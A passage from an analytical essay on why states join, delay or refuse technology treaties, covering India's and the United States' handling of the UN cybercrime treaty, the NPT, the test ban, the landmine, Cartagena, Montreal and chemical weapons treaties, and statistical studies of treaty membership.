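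This explanation is plausible because India has long worried about foreign access to data. But the UN treaty did not change between October 2025 and September 2026, so if India held back because the text gave it too little control, it later signed without gaining more control.

Other explanations concern Indian law. Tidke (2025), a lawyer writing a few weeks after the ceremony, mentions data protection standards and the Supreme Court's 2017 Puttaswamy judgment, which made privacy a fundamental right in India. In The Secretariat's *UN Treaty*, the retired police officer R. K. Vij goes through the text chapter by chapter and finds that most of the ten offences are already in the Information Technology Act, but some are new to Indian law. For example, the treaty makes illegal interception a crime, while India's interception rules do not punish agencies that wilfully misuse their powers. He also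 thinks that the definition of child abuse material may need to cover written and audio content, and that the treaty's police powers would require new infrastructure.

Joining could therefore have limited Indian agencies' freedom of action, as with traffic data under the Budapest Convention, though there is no direct evidence that this caused the delay.

There was also some doubt about how much India would gain. Rao reports an argument that several offences under the Information Technology Act carry maximum penalties below four years. Indian police could not use the treaty to obtain evidence of such an offence from abroad unless it matched one on the treaty's own list. Parliament could fix this by raising the penalties, but qualifying for a treaty would be an odd reason to lengthen prison terms.

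These legal points explain less than they seem to. India would have to accept new procedures for cross-border investigations only if it ratified the treaty. Rao attaches that duty to signing, but India could have signed in Hanoi and then spent years on its interception law. A government that delays signing for a legal review may be careful, undecided, or using the review as cover, and outsiders can't tell which.

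Some of the pressure to sign came from the courts. On 17 November 2025, three weeks after the ceremony, two Supreme Court judges were hearing a case that the court had opened on its own initiative about "digital arrest" fraud, in which criminals pose as police officers by phone or video and frighten victims into handing over their savings. The judges asked the Solicitor General, who represents the government in court, whether India had ratified the UN treaty. Odisha Bytes' *International Cooperation Needed To Combat Cybercrimes; SC Tells Centre* reports that when they learned it had not, they asked the government to reach a decision. According to Tidke, the court said that India could not curb such crimes without help from police forces around the world. The court could embarrass the government but not make it sign, because the executive decides on treaties in India.

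The size of the losses gave the judges a reason to press. Indians lost about 228 billion rupees to cyber fraud in 2024, roughly three times the previous year's losses, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital arrests* (2026). By July 2026 the government was preparing a law on digital arrests. Fraud of this kind often runs from call centres and servers in other countries, so India has an unusually strong interest in obtaining evidence from abroad. The same interest applied to the Budapest Convention, but the losses did not lead India to join it. Harm from cybercrime seems to make governments more willing to join a treaty they find politically acceptable, as the attacks of 2021 seem to have done in Brazil.

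India hosted the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, and the summit's declaration encouraged states to sign and ratify the UN treaty, which India had not yet signed. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, signed it in New York on 25 September, during the General Assembly. He wrote that the treaty "strengthens international cooperation for a safer digital future", and Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026) gives no other reason. Jaishankar met his Russian counterpart the same day, but neither side's published account of the meeting mentions the treaty.

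The date may have as much to do with the calendar as with any change of mind. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 13 signatures between 22 and 25 September, including those of Indonesia, the Netherlands, Norway and Kuwait. Ministers were in New York that week. Signing closes on 31 December 2026, after which a state can join only by accession, so any government that wanted to show support without yet committing itself had only a few months left to do so.

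India's eleven-month wait is not long compared with those of the other late signers. Canada took nearly nine months and Germany more than seven, though neither had India's history of refusal and Canada had been one of the strongest advocates of human rights safeguards in the text. The wait rules out the simple claim that India would join any treaty it had helped to write, but it is weak evidence of a deep objection to this one.

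India's signature of the UN treaty does not prove that the forum mattered, even though India never joined the Budapest Convention. India could have joined the older treaty only by accession, which would have bound it to the treaty's terms, while signing the UN treaty does not. Ratification would be much better evidence, but India had not ratified the UN treaty by early December 2026.

### The United States helps to write a treaty and does not sign it

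The United States helped to draft the Budapest Convention and belongs to it. It tried to prevent the UN cybercrime treaty, then helped to draft that too. The Biden administration supported the final text, and the American delegation joined the consensus that adopted it. According to GZERO Media's *Biden will support a UN cybercrime treaty*, senators objected at the time, calling the treaty a threat to privacy, security, free expression and AI safety. They wanted an exception for security researchers who break into systems in good faith, and a rule that unauthorised access is a crime only where there is malicious or fraudulent intent. Without these, they feared, the treaty could expose people to prosecution for red-teaming, which means attacking AI systems to find their flaws.

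When Azerbaijan signed in Hanoi, it declared under Article 7(2) that it would punish illegal access only where someone breaches security measures to obtain data or has another dishonest or criminal intent. The United States could make a similar declaration to protect its researchers under American law, but it could not make other parties do the same. An American researcher who tested a system in another country would still depend on that country's law.

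The American ambassador attended the signing ceremony for the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi but did not sign. "The United States continues to review the treaty," the State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had urged all governments not to join, and some in the security industry shared their concerns, according to SC Media. The review has shown little sign of progress since. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in March that Washington still opposed legally binding cyber treaties, though it was discussing the rules for how states behave towards each other online, which is a related but separate subject. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, confirmed on 4 December that the United States had not signed.

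Several factors probably contribute. The United States can already use the Budapest Convention's procedures with more than 80 other parties, so the UN treaty would mainly add states outside that group, including Russia, China and Iran, whose requests for evidence it would often want to refuse. But 32 parties to the Budapest Convention signed the UN treaty in Hanoi, including Britain and Australia, which both argued that they could influence how states apply it from within. The Trump administration distrusts multilateral agreements, and Just Security thought it unlikely to ratify what the previous administration had accepted. Even a president who supported the treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

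The American case is stronger evidence than India's against the idea that states stay out because they were excluded from drafting. The United States took full part in the negotiations, and its allies largely shaped the text, but more than a year after the treaty opened it has not even signed. Japan, Israel and New Zealand also negotiated but did not sign in Hanoi, and none of them had signed by the end of September 2026. Taking part in the drafting does not seem to be enough to make a state join when its government doubts the value of the treaty or of treaties in general.

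### Signed by many, binding on nobody

By 4 December 2026 the UN treaty had 96 signatories, counting the European Union, and three ratifications, according to Propp. The depositary's register, the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, showed 79 signatories in July. The count rose to 82 by early September and to 95 after the signatures during the General Assembly. All three ratifications came before July, from Qatar in February 2026 and from Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April.

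The treaty enters into force 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies or accedes, so it needs 37 more. An instrument from the European Union would not count in addition to those of its members. *EAM Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, wrongly states that the treaty entered into force in 2025 after 40 countries had signed it. The writer mistook signatures for ratifications. The report also gives the number of signatories at the end of 2025 as 93, but the register shows 74.

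All three states attached conditions when they ratified. Each rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, as the Soviet Union and China had done with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Qatar also declared that it was not bound by Articles 14 to 16, which cover child abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying that they conflict with Islamic law and national values. Vietnam declared that it would carry out the treaty on the basis of agreements with other states and the principle of reciprocity. If many states attach such conditions, the parties' duties will vary a good deal by the time the treaty reaches its fortieth ratification.

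Its members have also not agreed on how to run it. In January 2026 they failed to adopt rules for the Conference of the States Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty, mainly because they disagreed about the role of civil society groups. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that the terms were still in dispute in late November. In January 2027 governments will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. The negotiating committee already has a mandate for one, which includes additional offences. Propp sees this as a chance for Russia to revive the speech offences it failed to get into the treaty in 2024.

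India also wanted some of those offences, so a protocol adding them might make the treaty more attractive to it. Other governments signed because the democracies had kept such offences out, and a protocol gives them a reason to wait before ratifying. They would not have to join the protocol, but they would face the same kind of pressure for change as members of the Budapest Convention.

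## Refusal and acceptance in other technology treaties

The two cybercrime treaties alone are not enough to explain why India refused one and was slow to sign the other, because Indian officials objected at different times to the forum, the contents and the other members. Treaties on other technologies provide more evidence, because the same governments accepted some and refused others.

Important states have stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons; the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions; the Ottawa Convention, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines; and the Cartagena Protocol, which regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms. Almost every state belongs to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

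### Two classes of member in the NPT

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, places unequal obligations on two classes of members. The first class is the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for giving up their own. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs.

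India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India cannot claim it was excluded from the drafting, because it sat on the Geneva committee that negotiated the treaty. *Negotiating the CTBT*, by Arundhati Ghose, quotes a 1995 speech to the UN General Assembly by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. He said India and other developing countries had proposed the treaty as a balance of responsibilities, in which states without nuclear weapons would not seek them and states that had them would not refine them or build more. "This balance was never honoured," he said. Ghose was India's chief negotiator on the test ban, so her article presents her government's case.

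India also had a strong military reason to refuse. It lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later, in time to qualify as a nuclear power under the treaty. India did not test until 1974. The complaint about fairness and the fear of China both gave India reason to refuse, and the NPT case alone cannot show which mattered more.

Pakistan and Israel based their decisions about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly on their rivals' behavior. Pakistan long said it would join if India did. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, has argued that membership did not stop Iraq or Libya from pursuing them in secret.

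Other governments dropped similar objections when their rivals became less threatening. Argentina and Brazil had both denounced the NPT as discriminatory, but they joined in 1995 and 1998, after civilian governments had replaced military rule and the two countries had begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling six bombs, as apartheid was ending and the war in Angola, in which it had fought, was winding down. The treaty's unequal terms had not changed. Even France and China, which the treaty favoured, did not join until 1992.

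The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). One of the studies Hatz reviews argues that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The many weaker states that accepted inferior status under the treaty had other reasons, including protection by an ally, access to civilian nuclear technology, and the assurance that their neighbours would accept the same limits.

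Staying out of the NPT also became less of a disadvantage for India. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales to states outside the treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection and keep its weapons programme separate. India thus got much of what membership offers without joining. It could join as a nuclear power only if the five recognised ones agreed to amend the treaty.

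The treaty has worked fairly well without the three holdouts. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and nine have them today. American alliances also helped, since Japan and West Germany had less need of a bomb under American protection. But the treaty did not stop the states with the strongest motives. All three holdouts built weapons, and so did North Korea, which joined and then announced its withdrawal.

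### The test ban and its 44 necessary parties

The test-ban treaty gives every state the same duty never to carry out a nuclear explosion. It takes effect only once all 44 listed states have ratified it. These were the states that had research or power reactors when governments negotiated the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. By August 2026, 179 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 had not. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

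The nuclear powers themselves wanted this rule. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* reports that Russia would not join without China, and that Britain also insisted on the rule. None of them wanted to give up testing while a rival could still test.

India refused, objecting that the treaty contained no commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed period. It also objected that the treaty banned only explosions, so the established powers could keep improving their weapons by other means, such as computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. India argued that the ban would therefore restrict it more than them, because states that had carried out hundreds of tests had the data to make these methods useful, while India had carried out one.

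India's third reason for refusing the test ban was its entry-into-force clause. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996) records Ambassador Prakash Shah saying in August that negotiators had changed the clause after India announced that it would not sign. He called the result "implied coercion", because the treaty could now fail unless India joined. India proposed using the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause, which required 65 ratifications from any states, but the other negotiators refused. Under India's proposal, the test ban would have been in force for more than twenty years, though without India and perhaps without several nuclear powers.

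India then blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three. India's position had wide support at home. The foreign minister, I. K. Gujral, told parliament that its debate had shown a national consensus (Lok Sabha, *Statement re*, 1996).

Shah also said that India's opposition to the treaty was unrelated to any change in its voluntary moratorium on testing. In May 1998 India tested five nuclear devices, and Pakistan followed within weeks. A new government had taken office in New Delhi that spring, so Shah may have described his own government's intentions accurately. But refusing the treaty had kept open the option to test, and in June 1996 Indian diplomats had already added national security to their reasons for refusing. *CTBT at 20*, published by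 the Indian defence institute IDSA, maintains that India has kept to the treaty's fundamental obligation, but this is true only of the period since the 1998 tests.

India became more flexible after it had tested. In September 1998 Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the General Assembly that India was ready to conclude talks so as not to delay the treaty's entry into force beyond September 1999. The treaty still had no timetable for disarmament, so India's wish to test had probably been the larger obstacle. However, India never signed, and the American rejection of the treaty a year later removed much of the pressure to do so.

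Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying that it wanted the same status as the United States, which had never ratified. On the treaty's thirtieth anniversary in September 2026, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, again blamed the United States above all for the treaty's uncertain future. But Russia had accepted the same imbalance for 23 years, so the war in Ukraine and the collapse of its relations with Washington better explain the timing. Russia also gave up little by revoking its ratification, because the treaty was not in force.

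Even so, states have mostly stopped testing, with more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty is only partly responsible, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped by 1992, and France and China finished their last series a few months before signing. The treaty made the existing pause an expected standard of conduct, and its organisation runs a worldwide network that detects explosions.

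The expectation that states will not test nuclear weapons is under strain. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia both threatened late in 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny. Members could request an on-site inspection to settle such an accusation only if the treaty were in force. In a joint statement that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published 29 years after the treaty opened for signature, a group of governments urged the nine states whose ratification it still needs to sign and ratify "without further delay".

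### The two-thirds rule in the US Senate

An American president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can block it. Bill Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty on the day it opened for signature. When the Senate voted on 13 October 1999, 48 senators supported it, 19 short of the required 67, and 51 opposed it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, opponents mainly argued that the treaty would hamper the modernisation of American weapons and that other states could cheat undetected. It counts 22 treaties that the Senate has defeated on the floor.

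That count understates the obstacle, because presidents and committee chairs usually avoid votes they expect to lose. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has been pending in the Senate since 1971. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification of the test ban "immediately and aggressively" but never brought it to a vote. Joe Biden supported the treaty but did not push for a vote either.

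The Senate has nevertheless consented to demanding treaties. On 24 April 1997, during Clinton's presidency, the Republican-controlled Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. That treaty lets international inspectors into American chemical plants, which might seem harder for senators to accept than a ban on nuclear tests the United States had already stopped.

Delay would have hurt American interests in 1997 in ways that it did not in 1999. The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, five days after the Senate vote, whether or not the United States had joined. If it had stayed out, American companies would have faced limits on their trade in certain chemicals, and the government would have had no seat on the body that oversees the treaty. The chemical industry lobbied for ratification, and the United States had already decided to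 destroy its own chemical weapons. Senators who voted against the test ban in 1999 risked no comparable losses, because that treaty could not enter into force without the United States.

The two-thirds rule let a divided US Senate reject the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, but it does not explain why the Senate was divided. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. This rule was meant to prevent a treaty without the necessary parties, but it also removed the penalty those states would face for staying out.

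### Leaving the landmine treaty

Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Talks in the UN's consensus-based forum on conventional weapons, which later took up autonomous weapons, had produced only modest limits because the heaviest users of mines could block anything more. Canada therefore invited willing governments to write a ban outside that forum. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 states signed in December 1997 and that the treaty entered into force fifteen months later. Members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and may not enter reservations.

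This produced a strict treaty without the largest military powers. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Clinton supported a ban early on, but the United States argued that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). India has cited its long land borders. *Major Findings* (2025), by Landmine Monitor, which is part of the campaign that promoted the ban, lists 12 states outside the treaty that develop, produce or acquire antipersonnel mines, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia.

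The mine ban treaty achieved a good deal without the major holdouts. According to Global Rift's summary of the latest monitoring report, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 members have cleared all their known minefields. The treaty also seems to have influenced some countries that did not join. Abramson writes that until 2024 the United States did not transfer prohibited mines or produce new ones, and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But India and Pakistan both mined their border during their military standoff of 2001 and 2002, so Global Rift's claim that the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years is too generous.

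Five members have now left the Ottawa Convention. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March 2025. In their *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), published by Poland's Ministry of National Defence, they wrote that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025 and left on 10 January 2026, after assessing its defence needs in a deteriorated security environment, according to its Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Poland gave notice on 20 August 2025 and left on 20 February 2026.

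In its unusually frank notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025), Poland said hostile states might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". This asymmetry already existed when Poland ratified the treaty in 2012, because Russia was outside it. Finland acceded the same year, after delaying for years while it looked for other ways to defend its long border with Russia. Both governments accepted the imbalance when war seemed remote and stopped accepting it after Russia invaded Ukraine, though the treaty's terms had not changed.

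A border with Russia was not enough by itself to make a state leave the Ottawa Convention. Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026) notes that Norway was the exception among Russia's European neighbours in staying. Norway has a short, remote border with Russia and hosted the conference that adopted the treaty, so it had less to defend and more reputation to lose by leaving.

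The Mine Ban Treaty's exit rule may have encouraged early departures. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months expire, it stays bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to keep states from abandoning the ban when they were tempted to use mines, but the rule also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave beforehand. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave and instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

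Members of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention responded mildly to the five lawful exits. Their final report expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American states, complained that this was too weak. No member proposed a penalty, and the treaty provides none. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that his army would be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours of a threat. The treaty's president responded to Poland's plans in a statement, *Convention President on Potential Production and Deployment of AP Mines in Europe*.

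Most of this does not show in the membership total. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts it at 162, only two lower than before, because five states left while Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined. The Marshall Islands and Tonga do not replace Poland and Finland militarily. MAG also reports that mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals did not cause that rise, since the earliest took effect four days before the year ended.

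### Exporters outside the Cartagena Protocol

The states that refused to join the Cartagena Protocol were farm exporters, and no state's security was at stake. The protocol, adopted in 2000 and in force since 2003, requires an exporter to obtain the importing country's consent before the first shipment of living modified organisms intended for release into the environment, such as seed. The importing country may refuse even when the scientific evidence of harm is incomplete.

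The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay negotiated together against strict rules. They argued that importers would use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to protect their own farmers, in breach of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Talks collapsed in Cartagena in February 1999, partly over their objections. As a partial concession, the final text exempts bulk grain for food, animal feed or processing from the consent procedure and mainly requires information and labelling instead.

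The concession on grain did not bring in the largest exporters. Canada and Argentina signed but never ratified, and Australia did not sign. The United States cannot join because only members of the Convention on Biological Diversity may do so, and the Senate has never voted on that treaty. Uruguay did ratify, in 2011. The exporters' later behaviour suggests that they objected not only to the treatment of grain but also to the idea that a country may refuse a product without proof of harm.

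States with large farming industries do not always refuse. Brazil joined in 2003, when its government was only beginning to legalise modified soybeans. It later became one of the world's largest growers of modified crops, and the soybean industry would have had much more influence over the decision if it had come a few years later.

The exporters also gained a legal advantage from staying out. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions on modified crops at the WTO, the European side cited the protocol. In 2006 the panel declined to take it into account because the three countries were not parties to it.

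Holdouts weaken the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety less than they weaken arms treaties, because importing countries can enforce the protocol at their own ports. An American seed company must get consent from any importing country that requires it, even though the United States has not joined the protocol. It is harder to judge how much the protocol added, because the European Union would have restricted genetically modified crops anyway, and many poorer importers lack the laboratories and staff to use their rights under it.

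### How the ozone treaty brought in China and India

The Montreal Protocol, which opened for signature in September 1987, limited chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first. Rich countries had released nearly all of the CFCs already in the atmosphere, and the two governments did not want to make refrigerators more expensive for their people by switching to substitutes that Western companies had patented. The original text gave developing countries with low CFC consumption ten extra years to comply but only a vague promise of financial help.

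The protocol also made staying out costly. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them. The restrictions extended to products containing the gases, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted by showing that it was observing the limits, so the rules penalised producing and consuming the gases more than not signing.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face in complying. They set it at $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India a year later.

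The order of events suggests that the fund was necessary, since the threat of trade limits had been in the text since 1987 and had not persuaded either government to join. It does not show that the fund was sufficient, because the limits were only starting to take effect in the same years and substitutes were getting cheaper as Western manufacturers gave up CFCs. China, which hoped to export refrigerators, had more to lose from the trade rules than India did. The decisions to join can be confidently attributed only to the fund, the trade limits and cheaper substitutes together.

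The Montreal Protocol could take effect without China and India because, unlike the test ban treaty, it did not require ratification by specific countries. It needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting gases. This ensured that the main users took part without letting any single government block the treaty. China and India used little at the time, but their planned growth in use would eventually have undone other countries' cuts.

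Every UN member now belongs to the Montreal Protocol. Its members have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it originally controlled, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. The treaty succeeded partly because a small number of companies made the gases and the largest of them expected to profit from the replacements.

### The chemical treaty and its equal inspections

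The Chemical Weapons Convention opened in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Every member, including the great powers, must declare and destroy any chemical weapons it has. International inspectors watch the destruction and visit civilian plants that make listed chemicals. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. An American law allows the president to deny one on national security grounds, which makes members' obligations slightly less equal in practice than in the treaty's text.

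Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not send the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-member states, and since 2000 they may not trade a second group with them either. Many chemicals in that second group have ordinary commercial uses, so a country with a chemical industry loses trade by staying out.

India joined the chemical weapons treaty early, signing on the second day and ratifying in September 1996, while it was opposing the test ban. The United Nations summary *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996) records Shah saying on 11 September that India had ratified the chemical weapons treaty the week before, and that he expected the United States to follow in a week or two. The United States ratified it seven months later.

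Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention required India to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them. In 1997 it declared about a thousand tonnes of mustard agent, five years after promising Pakistan in a joint declaration never to acquire chemical weapons. It finished destroying the stockpile in 2009 under international supervision. Pakistan ratified the convention in October 1997.

Only four UN members have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt has long refused to join because Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

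Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes, which the United States had threatened after Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus a few weeks earlier. Russia had proposed accession as a way to avert the strikes. The threat got Syria to join quickly, but Syria complied only in part. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back, and investigators found that it used sarin again in 2017.

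By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, without Egypt or Israel joining. The treaty's worst failures have been violations by members, including Syria's use of chemical weapons and the Russian nerve-agent poisonings in England in 2018 and of Alexei Navalny in 2020.

### What India's choices separate

India refused the NPT, the test ban and the landmine treaty, and accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Cartagena Protocol and, after some delay, the Montreal Protocol. Taken together, these choices weaken some of the explanations Indian officials have given.

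Being left out of the drafting does not explain any of India's three refusals well. India helped negotiate the NPT and the test ban, and the campaign for the landmine ban welcomed any government that would accept a full prohibition. A general dislike of foreign inspectors does not explain the refusals either, since India accepted inspections of its military depots and private factories under the chemical weapons treaty.

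Unequal obligations explain some of India's decisions about treaties. India refused the NPT, which favours five states, and joined the chemical treaty, which favours none. The Indian diplomat Shah compared the two in August 1996, citing the chemical treaty as proof that states could agree to eliminate a weapon within a fixed time. But India has stayed out of the landmine treaty, which also imposes the same duty on all members. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time and paid their costs, and India joined once the terms favoured it enough. India seems to object to unequal terms only when they put it at a disadvantage.

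Military value fits India's choices better still. India had fought China and Pakistan and wanted both nuclear weapons and border minefields, while mustard gas was of little use to a country that could build a nuclear bomb. This explanation does not rest on the treaty refusals alone, because India's military conduct also shows what it valued. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, laid mines along the Pakistani border in 2001 and 2002, and has never used chemical weapons in war. The Cartagena and Montreal protocols did not cover weapons, so India could decide on the basis of cost.

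The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because India values its nuclear weapons both as weapons and as a mark of equal rank with the five recognised powers. A treaty that gave India equal rank but required it to disarm would test which matters more, and nobody has offered one. Military value also does little to explain India's refusal to join the Budapest Convention, where the sensitive issue was police access to data and India's wish for a UN treaty mattered more.

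### The six treaties side by side

| Treaty | Main holdouts | Reason given | Interest at stake | What changed minds | Results without the holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | India, Pakistan, Israel | Unequal duties; rivals' weapons | Nuclear deterrence, status | Easing rivalries, for Argentina, Brazil and South Africa | Few new nuclear states, but all three holdouts armed |
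| Test-ban treaty | United States, China, India, Russia and five others | No disarmament timetable; cheating; parity | Freedom to test and modernise | Russia reversed as relations with Washington collapsed | Not in force; testing rare |
| Ottawa Convention | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | Border defence | Cheap defence against invasion | Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove five members out | Over 55 million mines destroyed; outsiders still make them |
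| Cartagena Protocol | United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia | Disguised protectionism | Farm exports | Little; Uruguay joined late | Importers apply it at the border |
| Montreal Protocol | None now; China and India at first | Cost, and rich countries' responsibility | Cheap refrigeration | Fund and trade limits | Started without them, needed them later |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Israel, Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan | For Egypt, Israel's nuclear status | Regional deterrence | Trade limits in the US; threat of force in Syria | Declared stockpiles destroyed |

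These cases show patterns but not how common they are, since all six treaties are famous either because important states refused them or because almost no state did. Even if four of the six have serious holdouts, that does not mean two-thirds of technology treaties do. The treaties are also not independent. The same few governments appear in most rows, Egypt tied its decision on one treaty to Israel's decision on another, and the end of the Cold War made several accessions easier within about ten years.

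## Statistical studies of who joins treaties

Political scientists use records of hundreds of treaties and most of the world's states to find out which terms deter states from joining in ordinary cases. They record when each state signed or ratified and test which features of the state or the treaty correlate with joining. Most of this work concerns human rights and the environment, where treaties are numerous and usually open to every state.

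### Human rights treaties and enforcement at home

It is less obvious why governments join human rights treaties than why they join trade treaties. A state that lowers its tariffs under a trade treaty gets lower tariffs abroad, while one that promises its citizens fair trials gets only other states' promises to treat their own citizens fairly. *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?* (Hathaway 2007) studies more than 160 countries over several decades, using ratification as the measure of joining. It covers the UN conventions on torture and on discrimination against women, and the covenant on civil and political rights.

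International bodies barely enforce these treaties, so Hathaway asked who could enforce them at home. A government that tortures prisoners but answers to independent courts has reason to stay out, because a judge might hold it to the treaty, while a dictatorship with the same record can ratify with little risk. She therefore predicted that a poor record would deter democracies from joining but not dictatorships, and her results broadly supported this. Democracies with poor records are common enough to matter, since her data include 1,051 cases of a democratic state with reports of torture in a given year.

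The measure of abuse is weak because it depends on reporting. Journalists and lawyers in a democracy can document torture that a dictatorship would hide, so the difference in torture between the two may be larger than the data show. Democracies may also stay out for some shared reason other than fear of their own courts.

If Hathaway is right, a refusal can mean that a government takes a treaty more seriously than some of the treaty's members do. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, calls states that accept a treaty's principles but do not ratify it "false negatives", and her example is the United States. Other governments ratify without meaning to comply, hoping for credit or relief from criticism, so membership does not reliably show which states are committed to a treaty.

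### Whether joiners were already inclined to comply

If a treaty's members behave better than non-members, the treaty may have changed their behaviour, or it may have attracted states that were going to behave that way anyway. Statisticians call the second possibility selection. Gym members, for example, are fitter than non-members partly because fit people join gyms.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined selection in one article of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for ordinary transactions such as imports. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the article restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and the others did so in 76 per cent. Simmons had earlier allowed for measurable differences between the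 two groups, such as economic growth and currency reserves, and still estimated that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

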